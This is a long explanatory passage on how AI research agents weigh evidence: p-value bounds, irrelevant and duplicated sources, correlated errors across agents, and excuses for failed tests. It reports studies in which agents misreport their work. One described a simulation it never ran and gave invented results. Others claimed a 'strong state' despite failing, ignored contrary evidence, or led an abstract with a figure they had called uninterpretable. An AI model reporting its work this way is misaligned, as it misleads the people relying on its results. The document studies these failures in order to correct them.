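Calculating a likelihood ratio requires an assumption about the size of the effect, which an agent's report often omits. A formula that Sellke, Bayarri and Berger popularised gives an upper limit from the p-value alone:

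maximum likelihood ratio = −1 / (e × p × ln p), for p below 1/e (about 0.37)

Sellke (2017), in *On the Interpretation of P-Values*, compares how p-values are distributed with and without an effect. When there is no effect, valid p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their density is 1 everywhere. When there is an effect, they bunch near 0 with some density f(p), so the likelihood ratio for a particular p-value is f(p)/1, or just f(p). Sellke models this density as f(p) = ζp^(ζ−1), where 0 < ζ ≤ 1. A ζ of 1 gives the even spread, and smaller values bunch the p-values more tightly near 0.

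For any given p, one of these curves is highest. Setting the derivative of ln f(p) with respect to ζ to zero gives 1/ζ + ln p = 0, so that curve has ζ = −1/ln p. Substituting this value into f(p) gives the formula. At p = 0.05, ζ is about 0.33 and the limit is about 2.5. When p is above 1/e, the flat curve is highest and the limit is 1.

The table applies the formula to the first four supplement datasets. For comparison, it gives the exact ratio if each study had 80% power at a one-sided 0.05 threshold, and the highest ratio that any single effect size could produce.

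| Dataset | p-value | Misreading (1/p) | Bound | Ratio with 80% power | Highest for any effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08 | 12.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| B | 0.10 | 10 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| C | 0.15 | 6.7 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| D | 0.30 | 3.3 | 1.02 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

The last two columns use the formula for a normally distributed test statistic z, which is exp(δz − δ²/2), where δ is the value of z expected if the effect exists. For 80% power, δ is about 2.49. Dataset A has z = 1.41, so the formula gives 1.5.

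Dataset A is the strongest evidence in the report. At the bound of 1.8, it would raise a 20% prior to at most 31%. Dataset C, which the agent called a "consistent trend", counts against the hypothesis if the study had 80% power, because such a study would usually have found a clearer effect if the hypothesis were true. Dataset E has a p-value above 1/e, so under the bound it provides no support for the hypothesis.

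### Conditions on the bound

The bound applies only to a valid p-value that nobody selected for being small. It also assumes a precise null hypothesis, meaning that an effect of about zero is a serious possibility. Bayarri and colleagues give the example of adding steroids to chemotherapy, which could easily make no difference to a cancer. If the question is whether a new radiation therapy is better or worse than chemotherapy, there is no reason to expect a difference of exactly zero, and the p-value is less misleading. A precise null is reasonable for the supplement because it could plausibly do nothing.

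The bound also requires, roughly, that the p-values of real effects bunch more and more tightly as they approach zero. This tends to hold when the possible effects vary in size and small ones are at least as likely as large ones. If the hypothesis predicts one exact effect size, the ratio can exceed the bound, as the last column of the table shows. In one-sided tests, the ratio can exceed it slightly even with a range of effects. In the HIV trial, the ratio was 5.6, against a bound of about 4.7, for the most favourable range in which larger effects were no more likely than smaller ones. Sellke found that the excess is usually small for one-sided tests like those in the supplement example, but it can be large for t-tests on a handful of observations.

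An agent should not use the bound as the likelihood ratio. In an extreme example from Bayarri and colleagues, a test with only 6% power gives p = 0.001. The bound is 53, but the actual ratio is 1.6, because a result that extreme is almost as rare with the effect as without it. The gap is usually smaller in practice. Bayarri and colleagues also compared the bound with estimated ratios for several hundred significant findings in epidemiology, genetics and ecology, and many of the ratios were fairly close to it.

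The formula doesn't work in reverse either, though some astronomers have used it to turn a likelihood ratio into a p-value. *Bayesian Model Comparison and Significance* (2025) objects that a p-value has meaning only for a particular test, and the reversed calculation doesn't specify one.

### When a real result is irrelevant

Suppose an agent is testing whether a gene regulates an inflammation pathway, a group of genes that become active together in inflamed tissue. Across 500 tumour samples, the gene's activity correlates with the pathway's (p = 0.0001). The p-value is valid and the correlation is real. But some samples contain more immune cells than others, and both the gene and the pathway are active in immune cells, so their activity would be correlated even if the gene didn't regulate the pathway. If the probability of finding the correlation is 95% when the gene regulates the pathway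 and 90% when it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06.

The bound for a p-value of 0.0001 is 400, but that is for a correlation versus no correlation. The agent's hypothesis is that the gene regulates the pathway, and a correlation is expected whether or not it does. Collecting more samples would make the p-value smaller but leave the likelihood ratio for regulation near 1. Switching the gene off would be a better test. If pathway activity falls in 70% of such experiments when the gene regulates it and in 10% when it doesn't, a fall has a likelihood ratio of 7.

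POPPER, a system in which agents test hypotheses in sequence, screens proposed tests for relevance before running them. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) pairs one study with two causal questions, one that the study addresses and one that it doesn't, and gives credit only if the right label for both can be read from the model's internal state. Pairing questions this way would also work for checking an agent. In the gene example, a user could ask the agent whether the correlation supports "this gene regulates the pathway", and then whether it supports "this gene is active in the same cells as the pathway". An agent that gives the same answer to both has not considered what the correlation is evidence for.

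Language models don't reliably give irrelevant text zero weight. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with different kinds of text attached and recorded the models' stated confidence. Both models are now several generations old. On science questions, attaching a passage from a different question lowered GPT-4o's average confidence from 92.5% to 86.1% and GPT-3.5's from 85.1% to 71.4%. An agent that counts irrelevant results as support makes the opposite error, because its confidence rises.

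Kim and colleagues also tested "coincidental" evidence, which reaches the right answer by luck or bad reasoning. On maths problems, a faulty solution with the correct final answer raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 74% to 98.8%, almost as high as a sound solution did (99.8%). GPT-4o's confidence instead fell from 92.4% to 83.0%. GPT-3.5's increase in confidence was partly justified, since the text gave away the answer and the model's accuracy rose from 8% to 84%. In research, nobody supplies the right answer, so an agent that can't tell a sound argument from a lucky one can become more confident without becoming more accurate.

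*Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) found related problems in medical diagnosis. It added either repeated findings or irrelevant text to the same patient cases. Neither addition contained new information about the diagnosis, but the models' next response differed between the two versions in 5.5–34.4% of comparisons.

### Whether models change their beliefs by the right amount

A user can work out how much weight an agent gave a result by asking how probable it thought the hypothesis was before and after seeing that result. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measures this weight as the change in the logarithm of the odds, which equals the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the model implicitly used. If the supplement agent moved from 20% to 50% after seeing dataset A, its odds went from 1:4 to 1:1, which implies a likelihood ratio of 4,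 although no effect size could justify a ratio above 2.7.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, compared models' updates with exact answers. In their simulated task, a model must identify a fictional protein from experimental results. The prompt states the prior probability of each protein and how each tends to behave in each experiment, so the correct posterior follows from Bayes' rule. In one case with four proteins, a single measurement made the leading candidate 29 times as probable as the runner-up. Without a reasoning step, Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B put the two at 64% and 36%, less than 2 to 1. With reasoning turned on, it gave the exact answer.

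A harder version requires a simulation because the probabilities have no simple formula. Without a way to run code, Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model, correctly identified that it needed a simulation, but it then described running one and reported invented results. It gave one protein a probability of 85% when the correct figure was 26%. When it could run code, its answers for all four proteins were within 1.5 percentage points of the correct probabilities.

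These results are encouraging about the arithmetic, but Filbry and colleagues gave the models the hardest part, the probability of each result under each hypothesis. A research agent has to estimate those probabilities itself. In the gene example, realising that the correlation would be 90% likely even without any regulation is much harder than multiplying by 1.06.

Other studies find that models update too much. *BayesBench* (2026) tested seven open-weight models and found that the larger ones could make extreme predictions in a coin-flipping task when the evidence justified only moderate ones. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that reasoning models over-reacted to new data. Updating may also worsen over long tasks. In strategic games, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' roughly Bayesian updating deteriorated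 as the interaction went on. An agent that runs for hours should therefore store its odds in a file and update them with code.

Filbry and colleagues also found that probabilities a model gives in separate conversations often contradict each other. In most settings, more than half of the sets of probabilities they checked broke a basic rule, such as that the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 1. When the model gave the whole set in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one case in 30 for Gemma. An agent should therefore estimate both probabilities in a likelihood ratio in the same conversation.

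### A record for each test

An agent can record what each test is worth in five steps:

1. **Prediction.** Before running the test, write down what the hypothesis predicts and what would happen if it were false. If the two predictions are the same, the test is irrelevant. Deciding this in advance stops the agent from calling a test irrelevant because it failed.
2. **Power.** State the smallest effect that would matter and the probability of detecting it. Bayarri and colleagues advise assuming too small an effect over too large a one, because researchers tend to be optimistic.
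3. **Result.** Give the exact p-value, the estimated effect and its direction, along with any problems in the data.
4. **Likelihood ratio.** Calculate it from the power and the result where possible. Otherwise, estimate the two probabilities and check that the ratio does not exceed what the p-value allows.
5. **Reason.** Explain where the probabilities came from, so that someone else can dispute them.

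The table shows what the record might look like for two of the examples, assuming that dataset A had 80% power.

| | Dataset A | Gene correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Lower blood pressure in users; no difference if the supplement does nothing | A correlation, whether or not the gene regulates the pathway |
| Power | 80% | 95% |
| Result | p = 0.08, in the predicted direction | p = 0.0001, in the predicted direction |
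| Likelihood ratio | 1.5 | 1.06 |
| Reason | Calculated from power and p-value; lower if users also exercise more | Differences in immune cells would produce the correlation 90% of the time anyway |

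## Checking whether the lines of evidence are independent

An agent can multiply the likelihood ratios from several tests only if the tests are independent. This means their errors are unrelated, so if the agent already knew whether the hypothesis was true, one result would not help it predict another. Independent tests can agree because the effect is real, but tests that agree because they used the same unusual patients are not independent.

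### How tests overlap

Lines of evidence overlap most obviously when they share participants, as can happen when the participants in datasets A and B all came from one hospital. Agents also tend to analyse one dataset many times with different statistical models, as in the NIBench variants, which all used the same participants.

Papers can also share the same data. A single clinical trial can produce a main report and separate papers on subgroups, safety and long-term follow-up, each with its own title and identifier. An agent searching the web may find the same result again in a press release and in news stories copied from it. If the user runs five agents on one language model, they may all misread a paper in the same way.

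Even tests with no data in common can share errors. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026), a paper on combining reports from many agents, points out that distinct datasets can sample the same population and that documents can share an unrecorded source. In the supplement example, the users' exercise habits could bias all five datasets in the same direction, even if no patient appeared in more than one.

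### The effective number of tests

A standard formula converts a number of overlapping tests into the number of independent tests that would carry the same information:

effective number = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Here k is the number of tests and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two tests. Five tests whose errors are correlated at 0.6 provide as much evidence as 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent tests.

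The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each of k estimates has error variance v and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has variance (v/k) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ]. The average of n independent estimates has variance v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number.

| Correlation of errors | 5 tests are worth | 20 tests are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
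| 0 | 5 | 20 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Averaging any number of tests gives at most as much evidence as 1/ρ independent tests, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Averaging reduces the error that differs between tests but not the error they share, so at a correlation of 0.6 a thousand tests provide less evidence than two independent ones.

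Bara shows that the formula is exact when the errors are normally distributed, every test is equally precise and every pair has the same correlation. Under those conditions, it also corrects a combined likelihood ratio by raising the product of the separate ratios to the power 1/[1 + (k − 1)ρ]. For five results with a ratio of 1.5 each, a correlation of 0.6 cuts the combined ratio from 7.6 to 1.8, so a 20% prior rises to about 31% instead of 65%. Outside those conditions, the formula is an approximation.

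ρ is hard to estimate. For two studies that estimate the same quantity in the same way, it is roughly the number of shared participants divided by the square root of the product of the two sample sizes. Two studies of 500 people with 300 in common have a ρ of about 0.6. For several analyses of one dataset, an agent can resample the participants with replacement a thousand times, run every analysis on each sample, and calculate the correlations between the estimates. Neither method detects a shared bias, such as one caused by the exercise habits of supplement users.

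### Three reports that are each 65% reliable

Many lines of evidence are yes-or-no statements, so a formula for normally distributed errors doesn't strictly apply to them. Suppose a report is right 65% of the time, whichever answer is true. Its likelihood ratio is 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86, so one report raises a 50% probability to 65%. Three independent reports that agree have a combined ratio of 1.86³, or about 6.4, and raise the probability from 50% to about 86%. Three copies of one report raise it only to 65%.

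Most real overlap lies between these extremes. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates the exact values for reports that share a source but can each misstate it. It varies how often the source is right and how often a report misstates it, while keeping each report 65% reliable overall. At a correlation of 0.6, for example, the source is right 69% of the time and each report misstates it 10% of the time.

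| Correlation between reports' errors | Exact worth of three agreeing reports | Worth by the formula | Probability, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 1.36 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 65% |

Agreement between reports makes it less likely that any of them misstated the source, but it can't show that the source was right. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first few reports. At a correlation (ρ) of 0.6, the second agreeing report adds about a quarter as much evidence as an independent report would, and the third adds only 0.03 as much. The formula slightly overstates the evidence in the middle rows, but the error is small compared with the usual uncertainty about ρ.

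### Why "count each source once" can backfire

A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. This is correct when the reports are copies of each other, but as the table above shows, it discards two-thirds of the evidence when three reports from one source err independently.

Shao and colleagues tested the instruction on 2,976 small problems, 744 at each of the four levels of correlation. Each problem had a yes-or-no question with a stated prior probability and two sources with three reports each. The prompt gave every number needed to calculate the exact answer, including the reliability of the reports. Each model answered with a probability, once without the instruction and once after being told to use only the earliest report from each source. The error is the squared difference between the model's answer and the exact probability, so a positive change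 in the table means the instruction made the answers worse.

| | Change in error when reports err independently | Change in error when reports are fully dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.044 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.044 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.030 | −0.030 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −0.014 | −0.003 (not distinguishable from 0) |

Opus and Sol gave the exact probability in almost every problem before they received the instruction. They then followed it perfectly, so their answers became as wrong as the instruction itself, typically off by about 21 percentage points when the reports were independent.

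Haiku gave agreeing reports too much weight. It treated three fully dependent reports as worth about 2.9 independent ones instead of 1, so the instruction corrected a mistake. When the reports were independent, the instruction replaced a small error with a larger one. Luna tended to repeat the prior probability and ignore the reports. Its answers matched the rule in only 165 of the 744 problems with independent reports, but the instruction improved them by moving them somewhat closer to the evidence.

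So the instruction helps a model that overcounts truly redundant evidence. How closely a model follows the instruction doesn't reliably predict whether the instruction helps, since the two models that followed it most closely lost the most.

When the reports are independent, taking the majority view of each source's three reports, instead of keeping only the earliest, cuts the rule's error from 0.045 to 0.019. This is because the earliest report may disagree with the other two.

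Shao and colleagues also tried a milder note, telling the model that copies add nothing, that different original reports from one source may add something, and that it should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. The note raised error by at most 0.0002 for any of the four models at any level of correlation, but its average benefit was also tiny, at most 0.002. Count-once did clearly better than the note for Haiku at correlations of 0.6 and 1, and for Luna when the reports were independent.

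A research agent faces a harder task, because nobody tells it the correlation. When Shao and colleagues gave Opus and Sol the exact figures, both models matched the full-information answer in all 998 problems. When they replaced those figures with a verbal description of the dependence, the matches fell to 319 for Opus and 435 for Sol. Some of the misses were unavoidable, because the models no longer had enough information to calculate the answer.

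### Two papers from one trial

Agents that read medical literature have to recognise when two papers report the same trial and take that into account when weighing the evidence. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested these two abilities separately. One of the claims used in the test was that the drug erenumab reduces the frequency of migraines. The model first saw the main report of the STRIVE trial. The candidates for new evidence were a later analysis of STRIVE and the main report of a different trial, ARISE.

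OpenAI's GPT-5.5 chose ARISE in 10 of 10 calls when asked which paper added independent evidence. When asked in separate calls how well the evidence supported the claim after the later STRIVE paper was added, it marked that paper as independent corroboration in 5 of 5. The same thing happened with a claim about asthma and one about kidney disease.

GPT-5.5 recognised exact repeats of a passage as duplicates every time. However, it treated a second paper as independent evidence when that paper had a new title and new results but used the same patients.

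Differences between the prompts may explain part of the gap. In the comparison prompt, Krishna and colleagues specified that a second paper on the same trial is not independent. Their prompt for the overall judgment did not define independence, so GPT-5.5 may have used a looser definition.

A later version of that prompt supplied the definition. It displayed trial identifiers and told the model to group the papers by study before judging the claim. It also said that several papers from one study "may add detail" but do not count as separate corroboration. In each of two new sets of papers, one on HIV treatment and one on lung cancer, this cut GPT-5.5's error from 4 of 5 calls to 0 of 5. The model still credited the independent trial in 5 of 5 calls, so the prompt had not just made it less likely to credit evidence in general.

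The instruction did not work for every model. Two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, still made the error in all 5 calls on each topic. On lung cancer, Ministral-3-8B made the error in 5 of 5 calls without the instruction and 0 of 5 with it. It gave no usable answers on HIV.

The study covers only 14 medical claims, all selected by the researchers. Only five of them isolate the question of shared trials, and only two of those five were used to test grouping. Running the same prompt five times shows whether a model is consistent, but it doesn't replace testing five different claims. The results show that a model can identify a shared trial and still double count it, but not how often this happens.

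Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, found large differences between models on a bigger set of invented disputes. They varied whether the reports rested on independent evidence and measured how often this changed a model's choice. The figure was 70 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 55 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.7 for GPT-6 Sol. The disputes had no single correct answer, and Sol based its choices almost entirely on the sources' track records, so a low figure doesn't necessarily mean a model made a mistake. But a user can't assume that a newer model gives independence more weight.

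### Copied reports

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found that at least 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles had a near-copy at another outlet. Most copies came from news agencies, shared ownership or syndication.

They then showed four language models false claims about invented people, so that the models could rely only on the reports. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted as true.

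| | One report | Three copies from different outlets | Three copies, labelled as one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two smaller models, Llama and phi4, accepted claims supported by word-for-word identical copies, and a note that all three copies were reprints of one story made no significant difference to either model. The number of outlets did affect both models. When all three copies came from a single outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%.

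With the note attached, Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected and accepted none of the claims, true or false. Three copies of a report should count as much as one, and the model had accepted 64% of the false claims after a single unlabelled report, so it seems to have treated the note as a warning that the story was unreliable. All four models are small or outdated, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

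Removing copies before the model saw them worked better than describing them to the model. In a simulated news stream, showing each model only one report from each detected group of copies cut the share of copied lies it accepted by 10–24 percentage points. It also lowered the share of true claims accepted, by at most 4.2 points when averaged over each model's runs.

This depends on detecting the copies. The text-matching program found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that three language models had reworded. Even a 92% detection rate is too low for a rule that accepts any claim with two apparently separate sources. With ten copies, the chance that at least one goes undetected and looks like a new source is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. Metales and colleagues also compared the names, dates and figures in pairs of articles. This caught 91% of the rewrites by phi4, but only 17%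 of articles that journalists had based on a shared source, because journalists usually add details.

Reports that share a source may be worded differently, and independent studies may describe the same finding in nearly the same words. Bara tested a program that grouped reports by the similarity of their explanations. Changing only the wording changed the program's estimate of the number of sources by 1.4 on average, while changing the true number from one to four changed it by 0.04. An agent should therefore trace where each report got its data and treat similar wording only as a reason to check for a shared source.

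### Several agents on one model

Asking more agents to read the same document is another way to multiply reports without adding data. Bara had a small Claude model read short memos about fictional companies and estimate each company's revenue from the figures given. The memos were slightly wrong about the revenue, and the model made further mistakes in its arithmetic. The mistakes had a correlation of 0.72 between readings of the same memo, so averaging many readings would not remove them as it would if they were independent.

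Treating repeated readings of one memo as independent produced badly overconfident estimates. The calculated 95% intervals contained the true revenue 94% of the time with one reading, but only 26% of the time with 32. When Bara instead used one reading from each of 16 different memos about the same company, the figure was 93%.

The effective-number formula explains the difference. Any two readings have a correlation of about 0.81 because they share the memo's errors and some errors in reading it, so 32 readings provide only as much evidence as about 1.2 independent ones. Five agents would provide almost as much evidence at a sixth of the cost.

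Using different models should help, but it is uncertain how much. Shao and colleagues cite research showing that larger and more accurate models make highly correlated errors, even when they come from different companies.

Shared errors are also the hardest for another agent to catch. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave nine open-weight models arithmetic problems with a suggested wrong answer. Every model was more likely to accept the suggestion when it was that model's own most common mistake. Gemma 4 31B accepted its own typical mistake 65% of the time and comparable wrong answers 6% of the time. If one agent makes a mistake, it is likely to seem plausible to a reviewing agent that runs on the same model.

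The models largely discounted a second message that was identical to the first. A message that presented the same answer differently moved them further, though by less than it would have alone. Similarly, GPT-5.5 ignored exact repeats of the medical papers but gave weight to a new paper from the same trial.

A model can reject a piece of evidence when asked to check it and still rely on that evidence when solving a problem. Kawada and Kellis tested this with logic puzzles in which checking an answer is much easier than finding one. When asked only to check, 11 of 12 models rejected at least 90% of the invalid answers. But the models adopted 93–100% of the answers they had rejected when those answers appeared as suggestions in the puzzle itself. Similarly, an agent that can correctly explain why two tests overlap may still count both in its verdict, so it needs to write down the overlap and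 account for it in a calculation.

### Grouping the evidence before weighing it

The agent should start by listing the data behind each line of evidence: the dataset and version, where and when the participants were recruited, any trial registration number, and the model or program that produced the result. For a news story or review article, it should record the original study. If it can't trace a line of evidence to its origin, it should not count that line as a new source.

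Next, the agent should group lines of evidence that share data and save the grouping in a file before weighing any of them. A person can check that file in a few minutes. Krishna and colleagues point to Cochrane's handbook for systematic reviews, where the practice is to link all the reports of one study while keeping the useful information from each. A follow-up paper may not be a second trial, but it can still show that an effect lasted.

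The agent can then weigh each group, estimating the correlation from the overlap. Suppose datasets A and B have 500 patients each and share 300, which gives a correlation of about 0.6. With 80% power, their likelihood ratios are 1.5 and 1.1. Multiplying them as if they were independent gives 1.65, and correcting for the correlation lowers this to 1.65 to the power 1/1.6, or about 1.4.

The corrected ratio is slightly lower than A's ratio alone. B covers many of the same patients but has a less favourable result, which suggests that A's result was partly luck. An agent that counted the group once by keeping only its best result would miss this. The agent should combine all the results in a group, including the unfavourable ones.

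After that, the agent can multiply the ratios of the separate groups. If it can only guess a correlation, it should repeat the calculation with a low and a high value, such as 0.3 and 0.9. If the two values lead to different verdicts, the agent should report "undetermined".

Finally, the agent should ask whether one bias could have affected every group of datasets. Grouping the datasets by patient won't remove a bias from exercise habits, and neither will adding a sixth dataset of the same kind. A trial that assigned the supplement at random would be much stronger evidence, because exercise habits would be similar on average between the people assigned to take it and those who weren't.

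## Handling a test that failed

The supplement agent blamed the contrary result in dataset E on a dose that was "probably too low", and leaving out E is enough to make the combined result significant. The explanation may be correct, since scientists often have good reason to doubt a failed test. But an agent that explains away every failure will end up supporting whatever hypothesis it tests. So it needs to work out how much a failed test should still count when there is a reason to doubt it.

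### Four ways to explain a failure away

An agent can blame a failed test on noise, low power or, in machine learning, too little training. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gave agents five research problems from recent machine-learning papers. When intermediate results were poor, the agents tended to blame their settings or the length of training, not the method. One agent described its work as in a "strong state" while scoring about 17 on a task where an existing method scored 3,395.

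An agent can also blame a failed test on a side condition, meaning part of the setup other than the hypothesis. In *Position*, Eulig (2026) had agents look for a way to distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons, by the light they produce in simulated ice. An agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash proposed that light from muons arrives over a longer period. This held when the particles passed 10 or 20 metres from the detector, but at 25 metres the light from electrons arrived over a longer period. The agent attributed the reversal to "increased photon scattering" without testing this, and still called its measure robust.

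A third option is to reinterpret the failure as partial support. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that expected the main cause of battery wear to change with operating conditions. One cause dominated throughout, so the prediction failed. The agent then reinterpreted the result as transitions between processes within that one cause.

Finally, an agent can report the problem as a limitation and ignore it in the conclusion. Another agent studied by Fei and colleagues claimed that a simple model beat a neural network by 22.4% at forecasting heating and cooling demand. The network had barely learned anything, explaining less than 8% of the variance when, as the agent itself noted, more than 60% is typical. In its own review, the agent called the headline finding "uninterpretable", yet it opened the abstract with the 22.4%. Adding a naive forecast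 as a second comparison would have taken one line of code.

### Why some excuses are right

A hypothesis yields a prediction only when combined with other assumptions. For example, "the supplement lowers blood pressure" predicts a difference in dataset E only if the participants took enough of it for long enough and the blood pressure readings were accurate. When the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions must be false, but logic alone can't determine which. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine.

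Urbain Le Verrier twice explained a failed prediction of Newton's theory by proposing an unseen planet, and he was right only the first time. In the 1840s, Uranus was not following its predicted orbit, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to the position he had calculated. He later explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit the same way, but the planet he proposed, Vulcan, does not exist. Newton's theory was wrong, and general relativity accounted for the orbit in 1915. Both excuses were reasonable when Le Verrier made them, because each predicted something that astronomers could look for.

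Agents can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a good reason to discount a failed test. One agent studied by Fei and colleagues tested a method that helps robots pick objects out of bins. To save computing time, it shrank the images from 4056 × 3040 pixels to 64 × 64 and trained for 12 rounds instead of 139. Its version failed on all 50 test bins, while the published method succeeds 82–91% of the time. The agent listed these cuts as reasons for the gap, but still concluded that the hypothesis was "falsified in its strong form". A version that weak would probably have failed whether or not the method works, so the failure was almost no evidence against the method.

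### The likelihood ratio of a failed test

A failed test with 80% power and a 5% threshold has a likelihood ratio of about 0.21. With 30% power, the ratio is 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74, so the failure is only weak evidence against the hypothesis. Low power is therefore a valid reason to give a failure less weight, but the ratio already accounts for it. An agent that has used the right power shouldn't discount the failure again for the same reason.

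The right power for interpreting a failed test is the one the agent recorded beforehand for the smallest effect that would matter. Power calculated from the observed effect is below 50% whenever a standard one-sided test fails, so using it would make every failed test look underpowered.

Other excuses amount to saying that the test was faulty and would have failed whether or not the hypothesis was true. Suppose the chance of such a fault is 20%, and a working test has 80% power and a 5% false positive rate. If the hypothesis is true, the probability of failure is 0.20 (a faulty test) plus 0.80 × 0.20 (a working test that misses the effect), or 0.36. If the hypothesis is false, it is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.95, or 0.96. The likelihood ratio is 0.36/0.96, or 0.375.

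| Chance that the test was faulty | Ratio with 80% power | Ratio with 30% power | Probability after the failure, from 20% (80% power) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.21 | 0.74 | 5% |
| 20% | 0.375 | 0.79 | 9% |
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.87 | 13% |
| 90% | 0.92 | 0.97 | 19% |

The excuse weakens the evidence against the hypothesis but rarely cancels it, and it can never push the ratio above 1. To raise the ratio to 0.9 for a test with 80% power, the agent would have to believe there was an 87% chance that the test was faulty, and it would then have had little reason to run the test.

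The failure also makes it more likely that the test was faulty, and how much more depends on how probable the hypothesis was beforehand. If the hypothesis started at 20%, the failure raises the chance of a faulty test only from 20% to 24%, while the hypothesis drops to 9%. If the hypothesis started at 90%, the chance of a faulty test rises to 48% and the hypothesis drops only to 77%. Le Verrier was right to suspect a missing planet before he doubted Newton's theory, because the theory had a strong record. The supplement hypothesis has no such record, so its failure in dataset E is mostly a reason to doubt the hypothesis.

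Dataset E is stronger evidence against the hypothesis than "not significant" suggests, because the difference went in the wrong direction. With 80% power, the formula for a normally distributed test statistic gives its exact p-value of 0.85 a likelihood ratio of about 0.0035. Suppose there was a 20% chance that the dose was too low to do anything. If it was, E would look like a study of a useless supplement, with a ratio of 1. The overall ratio is then 0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.0035, or about 0.20. E is much weaker evidence once we allow for a low dose, but it still cuts the odds on the hypothesis to about a fifth of what they were.

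### Testing the excuse

These calculations need a probability for the excuse, and an agent that invents the excuse after seeing the result will tend to set that probability too high. One check is to ask whether the agent would have raised the same flaw if the test had succeeded. It should raise inaccurate measurement or differences in exercise habits in either case, because those can distort a favourable result too.

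A low dose is different, because it makes a success unlikely. With a 20% chance that the dose was too low, the ratio for a significant result would fall only from 16 to 13. So the agent can reasonably say more about the dose after a failure than after a success, but it has to use a probability it would have given before seeing the result. A user can get a fairer estimate by describing dataset E, but not the result, to a fresh copy of the model and asking how likely the dose was to be too low.

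Testing the excuse is better still. The agent could look up the doses in all five datasets. If participants in dataset A took no more than those in E, the dose doesn't explain why the results differ. If E includes people who took high doses, the agent could check whether their blood pressure was lower. If the agent suspects bad measurements instead, it could check whether blood pressure in E rises with age, as it does in most populations.

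Agents often skip checks that would take very little time. In one run described by Garikaparthi and colleagues, an agent was training a model when the training crashed, and the log file stopped changing at 12:57. The agent looked at the file at least six times between 20:46 and 22:13. It noticed that the time hadn't changed, but assumed the computer was holding back output and kept waiting.

The Gemini agent's scattering explanation also fails when tested. Eulig pooled many runs of the same simulation and found that light from muons was, on average, more spread out at 25 metres, the opposite of what the agent found. The order reversed in 5 of 26 single runs, so the agent had probably seen a chance fluctuation and invented a physical cause for it. The pooled data also showed almost no difference between the particles at 10 metres, so the agent was wrong to call its measure robust.

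Eulig proposes testing any such explanation by using it to make a prediction about a condition the agent has not used as support, then checking which way the difference goes. For example, if the explanation for E is correct, the supplement should work better in people who take more of it.

An excuse that passes its test also narrows the hypothesis. If the dose in E was too low, the claim becomes "the supplement lowers blood pressure above a certain dose", and datasets A to D support it only if their participants took more than that dose.

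### How often agents ignore contrary results

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* bases its figures of 68% for ignored evidence and 26% for beliefs revised after a refutation on a sample of its 25,000 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step in the sample with a category such as hypothesis, test or evidence. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled its own runs as well as the other models'. All three models are now outdated. In a check of 25 runs, Claude's labels agreed with human labels 95.7% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 92.6% of the time, so the labelling is probably not the main weakness.

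The 68% is the share of runs in which the agent ignored a result at least once, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. The 26% is a share of all the labelled runs, including any in which nothing was refuted, so the share with a revision is probably higher among runs with a refutation. Runs with ignored evidence were most common, at 82%, in tasks with a set procedure, where an unused result may do little harm. The rate was 60% in tasks that required agents to form and test hypotheses.

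Fei and colleagues found similar behaviour in newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They ran eight combinations of model and software on 100 research tasks each, and had another agent inspect the code, logs and reports. In 60.8% of the 800 runs, the research agent acknowledged contrary evidence and then ignored it in its conclusions. In 82.5%, it found a serious flaw in its own work and delivered the report without fixing the flaw.

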